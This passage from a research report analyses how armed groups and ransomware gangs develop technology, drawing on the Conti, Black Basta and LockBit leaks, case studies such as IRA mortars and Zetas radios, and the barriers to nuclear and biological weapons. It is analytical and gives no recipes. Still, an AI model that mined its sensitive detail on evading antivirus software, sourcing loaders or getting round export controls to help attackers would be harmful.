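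The second leak, in February 2025, exposed the chats of Black Basta, a group that several former Conti members had joined. Someone using the name ExploitWhispers released a year of messages, ending in September 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *On the murky trail of one of the leaders of Black Basta*, researchers confirmed that the chats were authentic by comparing the victims mentioned in them with known attacks. As further evidence, Tologonov and Fokker (2025), in *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*, point out that the group's leader sent no messages between 20 June and 3 July 2024, and that Armenia detained a Russian named Oleg Nefedov on 21 June. The security consultancy S-RM (2025) noted in March 2025 that nobody had independently verified that Nefedov was the leader, but German police have since named him as the suspected ringleader.

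In early May 2025, a hacker published the database behind the website LockBit's affiliates used to manage attacks. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) found usernames resembling those of at least seven earlier affiliates. They also traced 19 Bitcoin addresses connected to ransom payments, which would have been hard to forge.

These records are incomplete because Conti's members encrypted some messages separately and mostly dealt with victims through another system. The leaks therefore show much more about the group's staff and expenses than about its income.

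### Conti as an employer

According to Krebs on Security (2022), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, Conti had 62 employees in mid-July 2021 and 87 on salaries by the end of the month. Gray and colleagues reproduce this monthly budget, which a manager sent to Conti's leader for the part of the group he managed. The last column shows pay divided by headcount.

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
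| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Information on victims | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |

Conti also had departments for hiring, running its servers, and testing its software against antivirus products. The testers had to repeat their checks about every four hours because Microsoft updated its antivirus software that often.

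Conti recruited from criminal forums and ordinary Russian job sites. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) reports that recruiters removed candidates' names from their CVs before passing them to managers. Some recruits did not know they were working for criminals. One programmer, who had built the control system for a major piece of malicious software, asked what it was for, and a colleague told him it analysed advertising. When employees found out, the leader's policy was to offer them a raise. The group fined people for poor work and used the fines to pay the employee of the month a bonus of half their salary.

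Conti was also badly disorganised. Staff complained of working for days without a break, and many left. Several times a week, someone reported that the group had not paid for its servers or web addresses, and it repeatedly lost control of hacked computers as a result. In March 2021 the fund for these bills was $1,240 short. Gray and colleagues traced $1.2 million to a single senior manager, so the group evidently had the money but failed to pay.

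Black Basta had two offices in Moscow, where staff needed permission to leave and kitchen expenses were about $2,000 a week. SecurityWeek found that analysts disagreed about whether its chats showed a professional business or a gang full of internal conflict, but Conti's records suggest that a group can be both.

### How much of the technology is original

Conti's research team cost $150,000 a year. Adding the reverse engineers, who took software apart to see how it worked, brings the total to about $430,000. A second Krebs on Security article (2022) cites Chainalysis's estimate that Conti took at least $180 million in 2021. If the core group kept 20% of that, it had $36 million and spent a little over 1% of it on these two teams. Other parts of the organisation may also have done research, but total research spending would have to be many times larger to make up a substantial share of the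 core group's income.

The job of Conti's reverse engineers included finding new flaws in popular products, and the group's leader told them to study Windows 11 before its release. But some of their work was not original research. Check Point Research found that they also took apart rivals' software, including a competing ransomware program, while Conti was building its own.

Black Basta relied heavily on renting. Some of its most important tools were loaders, programs that install other malicious software on a computer. It rented one loader for about $4,000 a month. The owner of another offered a year of exclusive use for $1 million, but the group decided to rent it for a few months at a time.

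Black Basta took much longer to build its own tools. After a takedown of the loader it had depended on, the group needed a year to develop a replacement, and its leader complained that the new programmer was not as good as the old one. Its main programmer also spent two years on a private substitute for the standard tools that hackers use once they are inside a network. But when the leader wanted new ransomware in 2024, he expected a developer to build it from Conti's old code in about a month.

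LockBit developed its software steadily from a prototype in 2019. Castaño and colleagues compared two later versions and found that they shared more than 25 techniques, but the newer one was better at avoiding defences. The program encrypts files with published algorithms, so the group did not have to invent its own. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA as saying that LockBit's affiliates also used free tools intended for legal use. Conti bought legal tools too, and spent $60,000 on a licence for one commercial program that tests network security. Half of that money went to a company that secretly made the purchase for the group.

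The programmers who maintain this software are clearly skilled, since it has to work on thousands of unfamiliar networks while antivirus companies keep trying to block it. But the leaks mostly show people combining, updating and disguising technology that others invented.

### Buying unknown flaws

The main exception seems to be Cl0p, a group that has built five campaigns around software flaws that the makers did not yet know about. But even Cl0p bought the flaws, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, bases these estimates on its own cases.

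| Product attacked | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware knew of |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Hundreds | Very few |

The flaw used in the first campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks Cl0p earned tens of millions from the campaign. The MOVEit campaign may have done well too. If 2.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 organisations affected paid, Cl0p received 50 to 75 payments, compared with about 25 in 2021. The two campaigns after that apparently earned little. Cl0p stole data without encrypting it, and companies had learned that paying does not ensure that criminals delete what they stole.

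Most groups don't need unknown flaws, because many organisations are slow to fix the known ones. MBSD's *Behind Black Basta* (2025) found that Black Basta's members discussed how to use new flaws within days of their announcement. Security researchers had already done the hardest part of the work by finding and publishing those flaws.

### What the groups use AI for

Black Basta's members used ChatGPT to write formal letters in English, debug programs, translate malware between programming languages and collect information about victims. This saved them time on work they already knew how to do. The group's internal chat logs end in September 2024, though, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

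Later reports still describe AI mostly as an aid to existing methods. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Proofpoint, says that criminals increasingly use AI to write convincing emails and study their targets, rather than in the ransomware itself. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) links to a report of a possible exception, an AI-driven ransomware program that can attack servers without human help. One such program would not show that the large groups have changed how they develop their tools, and there has been no comparable leak from 2026 to show whether they have.

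### Mistrust and informants

Conti's managers did not trust their staff. They ordered weekly checks on their network administrators and several times dismissed many employees at once after a security breach. When one member complained that a senior manager was watching him handle a ransom, the manager asked how he could trust people who had never seen that kind of money.

Ransomware groups had reason to worry about leaks. In August 2021 an unhappy Conti affiliate published the group's training materials. A much larger leak in 2022 also revealed Conti's finances and helped to end the brand. Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* cites researchers who think that ExploitWhispers, who leaked Black Basta's chat logs in February 2025, was probably an insider too. Black Basta had listed no new victims since 11 January, so it may already have been collapsing.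 But the leak made a return harder, because investigators could now recognise the group's tools, servers and accounts.

Black Basta had tried to limit such damage by keeping its teams apart. Its leader even told the developer of the new ransomware to hide the project from the group's main programmer. The group therefore could not easily use its most experienced programmer on its most important new product.

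### Sanctions, arrests and Russian protection

Sanctions can reduce a group's income even if the police never catch anyone, because a victim that pays a sanctioned group may be breaking the law. Black Basta's leaders remembered that sanctions had stopped Conti's victims from paying in 2022. In 2024 they attacked Ascension, a large American hospital operator. They then decided to give it the decryption key for free, partly to avoid being sanctioned too, but the key apparently did not work properly.

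Arrests mostly affect members outside Russia. Paganini (2026) reports in *Ukraine–Germany operation targets Black Basta, Russian leader wanted* that Ukrainian and German police raided homes in Ukraine in January 2026 and identified two suspected members of Black Basta. According to The Record, both specialised in recovering passwords from stolen data. The authorities also issued an international wanted notice for Nefedov. According to German police quoted by Cyber Daily, he chose targets, hired staff, joined negotiations and paid the members. His arrest would therefore probably harm the group far more than the loss of two specialists.

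Nefedov had already escaped once, vanishing from an Armenian court two days after his arrest in 2024. The leader later told a colleague in the chats that Russian officials had flown in to get him out, though that may be partly a boast. He had clearly felt safe enough to travel before his arrest. Analyst1 (2025), a security company, lists trips to the Maldives, Dubai, Barcelona, Egypt and Turkey in the first half of 2023.

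Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the security company Intel 471 quoted in Communications of the ACM, says Russia tolerates these gangs as long as they cause no trouble at home and help its intelligence agencies when asked. This gives them something close to a safe haven, but the state can withdraw it. In early 2022, Russian authorities arrested 14 members of REvil, one of Conti's main rivals. In 2024, a contact warned Black Basta's leader that Russia's security service was looking for him over an attack on a country friendly to Russia.

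### LockBit before and after the police operation

LockBit is the best test of what police can do against a group whose leaders they can't reach. Between January 2020 and May 2023, it carried out about 1,700 attacks in the United States alone and collected $91 million from them. In February 2024, agencies from 12 countries seized its servers and got into its internal systems in Operation Cronos. The agencies found that LockBit often kept the data of victims who had paid, which gave later victims less reason to pay.

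LockBit reopened and stayed active through 2024, but Castaño and colleagues cite a Chainalysis estimate that its revenue fell by almost 80%. The police operation probably explains most of that decline, because the share of ransomware victims in general who paid fell much less, from 72.2% in 2023 to 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

The group also seems to have had trouble attracting experienced affiliates. The database that leaked in 2025 lists 75 users, of whom LockBit had labelled 62 "newbies" and only five "verified". LockBit had opened a low-level programme that affiliates could join for $777. The database contains 208 negotiation chats from just over four months, and in many the victim never wrote anything. One user's password was "Lockbit123", and the group stored its users' passwords unencrypted.

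### What victims pay now

Ransomware groups as a whole have lost less than LockBit did. Ransomware payments were probably about level between 2024 and 2025, while the number of attacks that groups claimed rose by half. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports Chainalysis's totals of $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, but Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more payments, so the decline may not be real. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 as $813 million, almost the same as its first estimate for 2025. On these figures, the average claimed attack earned about a third less in 2025 than in 2024.

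Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary widely, partly because they count different victims. Chainalysis puts the share at 28 or 29% for 2025. Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide pay. DCOD reports slightly under 9% for the first eight months of 2026, but it counts only victims whose decision became public, and those who pay have good reason to keep quiet. The Chainalysis and DCOD figures have fallen steeply over the years.

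Attacks can do as much harm as before even when ransomware groups earn less. Conti's attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021 led hospitals to cancel many appointments, and the service needed four months and an estimated $600 million to recover. @IT reports that a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage, slightly more than three times what Chainalysis counted in ransoms from all victims that year.

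### Why the money goes into more attacks

Black Basta took at least $107 million in its first 20 months or so, according to research cited in Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*. That could have paid for a serious research laboratory, but no single person or budget held all of it. If the group divided ransoms as Conti did, most of the money went to affiliates, who each had their own plans for it. The main programmer spent some of his share on a flat, a car and several businesses.

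An attack also pays much sooner than research. A group can buy access to a network and may collect a ransom within weeks, whereas Black Basta's private hacking tools took two years. Conti lasted about two years under that name, and Black Basta less than three. If a group has a one in three chance of breaking up in any year, it has only a 44% chance of surviving a two-year project. Even if the work itself was certain to succeed, a finished project would have to earn more than twice its cost for the group to break even on average.

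That calculation is a little too pessimistic, because people and code can carry over when a group changes its name. Nefedov is thought to have helped lead Conti before Black Basta, Conti's code was the starting point for his next project, and he had used the same hosting company for 15 years. But a group that changes its name to escape attention still has to discard some of what it has built. Nefedov told the developer not to reuse the design of an earlier program's control panel, since investigators might recognise it.

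The groups also have little need for better technology while the old methods still earn money. As those methods earn less, groups could do more research, but Coveware expects them to go back to encrypting data, find other ways to sell their access to networks, and cut costs by getting smaller. @IT describes a similar shift towards small, independent attackers, who are less likely than Conti to pay six people to do research.

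## What separated success from failure

Ransomware groups spent most of their money on more attacks because their existing tools were still profitable. Aum Shinrikyo spent millions on new weapons and achieved far less. Money and ambition are therefore poor predictors of what a group will achieve. Three more cases from START's project can help in the search for better predictors, because each group pursued one particular thing for years.

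### Mortars, radios and tunnels

The Provisional IRA's mortars let its members fire over the walls of fortified bases. Early models misfired and killed several of the people using them, according to The Irish Times' *Early IRA mortars 'unreliable'*. By the mid-1980s the weapon was reliable, and in February 1985 a direct hit on a police station in Newry killed nine officers. The death toll was partly due to the target, a temporary building used as a canteen. The army and police then strengthened almost every police station in Northern Ireland with reinforced concrete and steel mesh. Ackerman attributes the IRA's success with mortars to good organisation and access to materials, expertise and places to work.

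The Zetas built an encrypted radio network that eventually reached from Texas to Guatemala. Halverson (2016) writes in *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* that it lasted six years and gave the cartel an advantage over its rivals and the government. According to Newser, its builder, José Luis del Toro Estrada, known as "Tecnico", said in a plea deal that he had used legal parts and employed communications specialists to run it. Mexico's military seized 167 antennas and 1,446 radios in a single month, but said they belonged to a series of local systems rather than one national network. Both accounts may be right, because Reason's *Illicit Communications Networks Connect Criminals Worldwide* reports that the boss of each territory bought and maintained his own equipment.

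An analyst told Public Radio Tulsa (2011) that Mexican and American intelligence agents were certainly monitoring the Zetas' network, whether or not it was encrypted, and must have decided to destroy the antennas only when disruption became more useful to them than eavesdropping. If so, the network had a serious weakness, because it gave the authorities information about the Zetas.

Hamas dug its tunnels from land it governed. The case study in Ackerman's collection starts from Israel's claim to have destroyed more than 30 cross-border tunnels by August 2014. The main finding, according to START's *Intern team authors peer-reviewed journal article on Hamas*, is that the tunnels had only limited success as a means of attack. Hamas also used tunnels to move weapons, store supplies and train fighters, which did not require them to cross the border.

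Hamas's tunnel network kept growing. *10 Things to Know About Hamas Tunnels* (2023), from FDD, a Washington think tank hostile to Hamas, says Israel reportedly destroyed over 60 miles of tunnel in May 2021. Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, replied that the group had more than 300 miles and had lost only 20%. The two claims agree, but probably because Sinwar calculated the 20% by dividing Israel's figure by his own, so they don't confirm each other.

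### The cases compared

The table scores each effort on the three measures of success from the start of the report.

| Case | Did it work? | Did it serve the group's purpose? | Did it narrow the gap with states? | What decided the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aum's biological weapons | No | No | No | Probably no dangerous organism, and nobody acted on failed tests |
| Aum's sarin | Yes, in laboratory amounts | No | Slightly | A trained chemist, but no industrial engineers |
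| Low-profile narco-submarines | Yes | Yes | No, they only had to evade patrols | Local boatbuilders, and cargoes valuable enough to cover many losses |
| Narco-submarines able to dive | Unproven | No known deliveries | No | Few people with the skill, and long builds that gave the authorities time |
| Islamic State drones | Yes | Yes, for some months | Briefly, close to the ground | Commercial aircraft, control of cities, and opponents without defences |
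| Islamic State rockets and mortar rounds | Yes | Yes, until it lost Mosul | Little, since armies have long had such weapons | Factories in cities it governed, inspectors, and imported chemicals |
| Sea Tigers' boats | Yes | Yes | Yes, near the coast for over a decade | Fishing crews, bought engines, and a weak navy |
| Tamil Tigers' air wing | Yes | Slightly, through disruption | No | Factory-built aircraft, but only a handful |
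| Houthi missiles and drones | Often | Yes, against shipping | Partly, around one strait | Iranian parts and training |
| Roadside bombs in Iraq | Yes | Yes, as a way to kill soldiers | Partly, on the roads | Unguarded munitions, former soldiers, and many cells |
| Ransomware | Yes | Yes | No | Hired programmers, rented tools, and Russian tolerance |
| IRA mortars | Yes, after fatal misfires | Partly | Slightly, against fixed bases | A few specialists who worked on them for years |
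| Zetas' radio network | Yes | Yes, for about six years | Partly, in communications | Legal parts and hired specialists |
| Hamas tunnels | Yes | Partly, more for storage and movement than attack | Slightly | Territory, and simple technology |

Some of these scores could reasonably be one step higher or lower, but the overall pattern would be the same. Twelve of the fourteen efforts produced something that worked, eight clearly served their purpose, and only the Sea Tigers get a plain yes in the column about states.

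The opponent also had much more influence on that column than on the other two. A group can build a boat that floats regardless of its opponent, but whether the boat can challenge a navy depends on the navy, and Sri Lanka's was weak. Iraqi troops were also poorly equipped to fight drones. In both cases the group found a place where the government was weak, and its advantage lasted until the government adapted or took the place back.

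### Ackerman's five traits

Ackerman's comparison, as START summarises it, covers both why groups attempt complex engineering and why they succeed. START thinks that the usual reason to build, having no outside source for something newly needed, was arguably a key driver for the IRA, the FARC and the Zetas. Ackerman's hypothesis is that the groups most likely to attempt such work and succeed at it are those that:

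- like taking risks
- will commit substantial resources for a long period
- have a specialised unit in a fairly secure location
- keep going after setbacks
- already have the necessary expertise or can get it fairly easily.

Aum's sarin and anthrax programmes shared four of these five traits. In both, the cult took wild risks, spent heavily for about five years, gave the work to a small team in its own buildings, and started again after most of its failures. The programmes differed only in the fifth trait, expertise, because a chemist made the sarin while a virologist tried to grow the anthrax bacteria. One case can't show that expertise matters more than the other four traits combined, but it does show that a group can have those four and still produce something harmless.

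The list also combines starting a difficult project with finishing one, and these may have different causes. A taste for risk surely makes a group more likely to start, but it is less obvious that it helps the group finish. The Colombian builders who did best were cautious and modified a familiar speedboat a little at a time, while the more daring submarine at Facatativá never reached the sea.

### Dolnik on why groups innovate

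Most violent groups never try to acquire advanced technology. *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns* (Dolnik, 2006) tried to explain the exceptions by testing ten factors on four groups. Three were innovative: Aum, the PFLP-GC (a Palestinian group that bombed airliners), and the Chechen battalion behind the Beslan school siege. The fourth, the Greek group 17 November, served as a contrast.

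The best predictor Dolnik found was an emotional attachment to a sophisticated weapon, or to innovation for its own sake. Asahara and the PFLP-GC's leader, Ahmed Jibril, both thought of themselves as inventors and claimed patents. Dolnik argues that a group without such an attachment will usually respond to new defences by keeping its old methods and choosing easier targets or attacking more often.

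17 November shows that money and time can make little difference when a group doesn't want anything new. It survived for 27 years with about 20 core members, including a beekeeper, several plumbers and a painter of religious icons. Two post office robberies alone brought in more than €1.1 million, and British investigators calculated that the weapons in its safe houses would have lasted over 275 years at its usual rate of attack. Yet it kept much the same methods throughout, partly because using the same weapons served as its signature.

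That last detail points to a difficulty with Dolnik's theory, which uses attachment to weapons to explain both why Aum innovated and why 17 November did not. He deals with this by asking whether satisfying the attachment requires a big jump in capability. That is a reasonable test, but it's much easier to apply once the group's history is over.

Ackerman thinks that a pressing need, with no outside supplier, pushes groups into engineering, while Dolnik thinks that need alone rarely does. The drug traffickers' case supports Ackerman, since patrols and profit explain their submarines well enough and nobody has suggested that a fascination with the technology played a part. But Dolnik was writing about terrorists, who can attack another building if one is well guarded, whereas traffickers have to get their cocaine across the sea.

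Researchers also differ on safe havens. *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021) cites an article by Ackerman and Michelle Jacome that uses the IRA's mortars to show what a haven makes possible. Dolnik uses the IRA to argue the reverse, counting it as an urban group, along with Germany's Red Army Faction, and pointing out that both were technically more inventive than guerrillas such as Peru's Shining Path. The IRA can support both arguments because "haven" can mean anything from a province to a farm building where a group can work without being questioned.

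Lucey's master's thesis compares the chemical weapons efforts of Aum and the Islamic State. He concludes that such an effort is more likely to be effective if the group has a safe haven or can change its technical approach. The finding about changing approach is partly true by definition, because he counts a useful switch to a simpler weapon as a form of effectiveness.

### Written technique and practised skill

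A group that decides to try must then get better at the work. Michael Kenney, a political scientist who has compared Colombian traffickers with Islamist militants, says it must learn both *techne*, technique that somebody can write down, and *metis*, practical cunning that is largely tacit. Lucey reviews a similar debate about chemical weapons, in which some scholars treat hands-on knowledge as essential, while others note that a group without it can turn to a simpler weapon. Groups can also hire people who have the skills, as the Zetas did.

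RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), by Brian Jackson and colleagues, puts more weight on the organisation. It divides learning into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge, which helps identify where a group failed. Aum acquired plenty of knowledge, including the results of its tests on mice, but its leaders would not interpret those results honestly. The IRA interpreted its failures well but stored much of what it knew in the heads of a few specialists.

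The Islamic State's factories suggest that Kenney and Jackson are each partly right. Written specifications let separate workshops make matching parts, but the people following them already had to know how to use a lathe.

### Which factors seem necessary

Skill comes closest to being necessary for success. Every effort that worked had somebody competent for each difficult step, though not always someone the group employed. The Islamic State relied on manufacturers' skill when it bought finished drones, and the Houthis relied on Iranian engineers' skill when they obtained guidance systems. Skill isn't sufficient, since the Facatativá submarine had Russian engineers and the authorities still found it before it was finished.

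That submarine's builders did not have enough undisturbed time. Every successful project also needed some, but how much depends on the project. A foundry needs a city whose rulers approve of it, a boatyard needs mangroves to hide it, and a roadside bomb takes very little undisturbed time. So arguments about whether groups need a safe haven rarely make progress unless someone specifies what the groups are trying to build.

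A group seems to need honest feedback to improve, though perhaps not to achieve a single crude success. Aum made sarin under the same leaders who ignored the mouse tests. But every group in the table that kept improving found out what had gone wrong and acted on it. The speed of feedback matters too. Iraqi cells could learn from several bombs a week and traffickers from each voyage, while Dolnik attributes some of Aum's failures to how seldom it attacked.

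Other factors help, but each has at least one clear counter-example:

- Aum had money and privacy, and its biological weapons harmed nobody.
- A strong leader can start a project, and Dolnik finds that innovation typically comes from the top. But Iraq's bombing cells and Colombia's boatyards had no common leader, and Asahara's authority is a large part of why nobody told him the truth.
- Traffickers could afford to lose boats, which kept them building. Aum could afford its failures too, and mostly repeated them.
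- Almost every group bought parts on the open market. So did Aum, and the Houthis still can't replace Iran's missile motors and guidance systems that way.
- Foreign supply gave the Houthis missiles they could not have made. But the IRA, as far as anyone knows, got little out of Libya's anti-aircraft missiles.

The effect of a simple, stable goal is less clear. It helped the traffickers, who have wanted the same thing for over thirty years. But 17 November's methods and targets were also very stable, and it developed almost nothing. Dolnik finds that groups whose aims shift tend to innovate more. The most likely explanation is that new aims lead a group to start new projects, while steady aims help it finish them. Aum, whose aims kept changing, fits this pattern.

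### How much fourteen cases can prove

The table has only fourteen rows, but eight factors that are each present or absent can combine in 256 ways. Most of these combinations have never occurred, so careful reading cannot separate the effects of, for example, territory and outside supply when the same groups tend to have both.

The same problem is worse in Dolnik's study, which has ten factors and only four groups. Suppose that none of the factors had anything to do with innovation, and that each had an even chance of matching the outcome in any one group. A given factor would then have a 1/16 chance of matching all four groups, and the chance that at least one of the ten did so would be 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. In fact at least three factors matched all four groups, which would seldom happen by luck. The bigger worry is that Dolnik already knew which groups had innovated when he judged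 the factors.

Researchers also keep returning to the same famous cases. START, Dolnik, Lucey and RAND all studied Aum. So did *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, whose other cases include the Palestinian hijackings of 1968 to 1970, the assassination of the Spanish prime minister Luis Carrero Blanco, and the IRA's attempt to kill Margaret Thatcher. Even if all five studies agree on a lesson drawn from Aum, the evidence for it still comes from a single case.

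The table mostly leaves out ordinary groups. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and explains that extensive testing exposes a group to surveillance. Like START's six cases, the table also leaves out projects that ended early. This makes engineering look more successful than it is, and is surely one reason why twelve of the fourteen efforts in the table worked. There is also some bias in the other direction, because case studies can't include methods that groups have kept secret.

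Hindsight also affects whether we call a group persistent or deluded. We call the IRA persistent for continuing to work on mortars that killed its own members, because the mortars eventually worked, but we call Aum deluded for returning to botulinum toxin after one complete failure. An observer in 1975 or 1993 might have struggled to tell persistence from delusion. The best available sign was probably whether the group changed anything between attempts, which an outsider could rarely have seen.

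It would be fairer to score a group before anyone knows how its project ends, which is still possible with the Houthis. They hold territory, have years of practice, see the results of their launches and have been trying to import machine tools. If those conditions are enough, the Houthis should be making their own missile motors and guidance systems within several years, but if Iranian supply was the deciding factor, they should be importing both for much longer.

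## Why no group has reached state-level technology

If the Houthis learn to make their own missile motors and guidance systems, they will roughly match what the Soviet Union could do in the 1950s. No known non-state group has built a nuclear weapon, a jet fighter, a satellite launcher or an advanced computer chip on its own. We can be fairly sure of this for jets and launchers, which are hard to hide once they fly. A group could have hidden an untested bomb or a small batch of chips, but there is no sign that any has.

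Most governments have not reached this level either. Nine states, fewer than one in twenty, have nuclear weapons, and only about a dozen have put a satellite into orbit with their own rocket. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, and they all buy a crucial machine from the same Dutch manufacturer.

Some private companies have reached state-level technology. SpaceX, for example, put a rocket into orbit in 2008 after three failed launches. But it worked in the open, hired experienced engineers, had government customers, and faced no attacks on its launch site. Armed groups may therefore struggle less because they aren't states than because they lack the legal standing and safety that states give companies.

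### Groups that became governments

Rebel movements that won power are the hardest cases for the claim. China's Communists were insurgents until 1949, and China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Underground Jewish militias in British-ruled Palestine became the core of Israel's army in 1948, and Israel is thought to have had nuclear weapons by the late 1960s.

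These movements built nuclear bombs only after each had gained a country, with taxes, universities and industry, and even then it took them about 15 to 32 years. They also had outside help. China had Soviet advisers, the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project, and Israel had a French-built reactor. Gaining a country is not enough by itself, since the Taliban have governed Afghanistan twice without coming close to any of the four technologies.

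The Islamic State is an intermediate case, because it governed cities but never had a secure country. In 2015 it made sulphur mustard, a chemical weapon. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) calls this the first successful synthesis of a chemical weapon by such a group since Aum made sarin some 22 years earlier. The quality was poor and the quantity small, and a single French recruit seems to have been responsible for the work. Control of Mosul probably helped, but the group still only managed to make a weapon that armies had used in the First World War.

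### Sites too large to hide

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), and making it takes large industrial plants. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) reports that experts consider this too complex, expensive and detectable for any known terrorist organisation. Such plants can also produce very little at first. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the wartime American project made only enough enriched uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the United States could not have had another of that type before January 1946.

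Large sites are also hard to keep secret. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that US intelligence could follow South Africa's nuclear programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and covert. Discovery does not always stop a state, which can defend a site or threaten retaliation. An armed group usually can't do either against a major air force. The Islamic State, for example, lost its drone workshops to air attack.

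Chip factories are even less suitable for a group in hiding, since a modern one costs billions of dollars and needs a reliable supply of power and very pure water. Biological weapons programmes can be much smaller, but they have failed too, so the size of the site can't be the whole explanation.

### Skills missing from the plans

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of the bomb and on designers' recollections. They argued that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the work of inventing them, even if they had the documents.

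Their best-known evidence is the Soviet bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium design. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin gave the work top priority, but copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to invent it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated.

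An American case avoids that problem. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose designers could read everything written at the first laboratory, Los Alamos. Dennis recounts that their first two tests failed, with one explosion too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. However, Livermore was testing new designs and materials, so lack of practice was only part of the reason for the failures.

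Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it. For a state that wants a bomb, this means a delay of some years, but a non-state group may not survive that long, so the delay can amount to failure. Dennis also says that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 fully skilled designers.

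Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, found similar delays in biology when she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet laboratory that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. Even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them, the virologists needed five years to learn weapons work. The Americans, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades. She adds that skill with one organism helps little with another, so a group that switches organisms after failing with one has to start again.

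Some of this knowledge becomes easier to acquire over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" but that laboratories now perform with a commercial machine. Ouagrham-Gormley warns against assuming that new equipment lets untrained people do expert work. Both are probably right, because a machine can make one step easy while the steps before and after it still need skilled people.

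### Supply chains and the A.Q. Khan network

Nuclear programmes also need equipment that few firms make and governments monitor. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the best-known effort to get round these controls. He appears to have brought knowledge of uranium enrichment to Pakistan from his work at the European company URENCO. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* (MacCalman, 2016) describes how his network later sold equipment and expertise to Iran, North Korea and Libya, at prices from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. The network had links to middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries and prospered through the 1980s and 1990s. Pakistan arrested Khan in January 2004, after years of American and British intelligence work.

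MacCalman overstates the case in concluding that a non-state actor could procure and sell a complete nuclear weapons programme. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having built a weapon, and Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used what Khan had promised. Even a much more capable recipient can gain little from outside help. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but Dennis thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's own work.

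The Khan network was also probably not a non-state actor in the usual sense. Christopher Clary, in a thesis quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, found that it grew out of the Pakistani state's own buying operation. Weiss, in a book review, cites considerable evidence that the highest levels of Pakistan's government approved it. A report quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes Khan as acting sometimes for the state and sometimes for himself. In all three accounts, he started with contacts and cover that no insurgent group has had.

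Albright and Hinderstein (2005) think Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges without the Khan network. If an oil-rich state with universities and an army needed that much help, an armed group would need at least as much. Export controls can clearly be evaded, but the only people known to have evaded them on this scale were buying for governments.

### What secrecy costs

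Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, describes a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency in terrorist groups. Leaders need accounts, reports and regular contact to check that members are doing the work and not stealing the money. But every message and receipt can help the police, and a group that cuts back on them to stay safe will know less about what its members are doing. The trade-off is probably harsher in engineering than in planning attacks, because people who build parts of the same device have to share their results.

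In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley makes the related argument that secrecy limits the spread of knowledge in laboratories. Her evidence includes state programmes such as the Soviet Union's, which secretly expanded after the country signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. In a debate about her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), she points out that the programme produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered organism in its last twenty years, despite enormous spending. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, adds that covert programmes in Iraq and South Africa chose people for loyalty over scientific skill.

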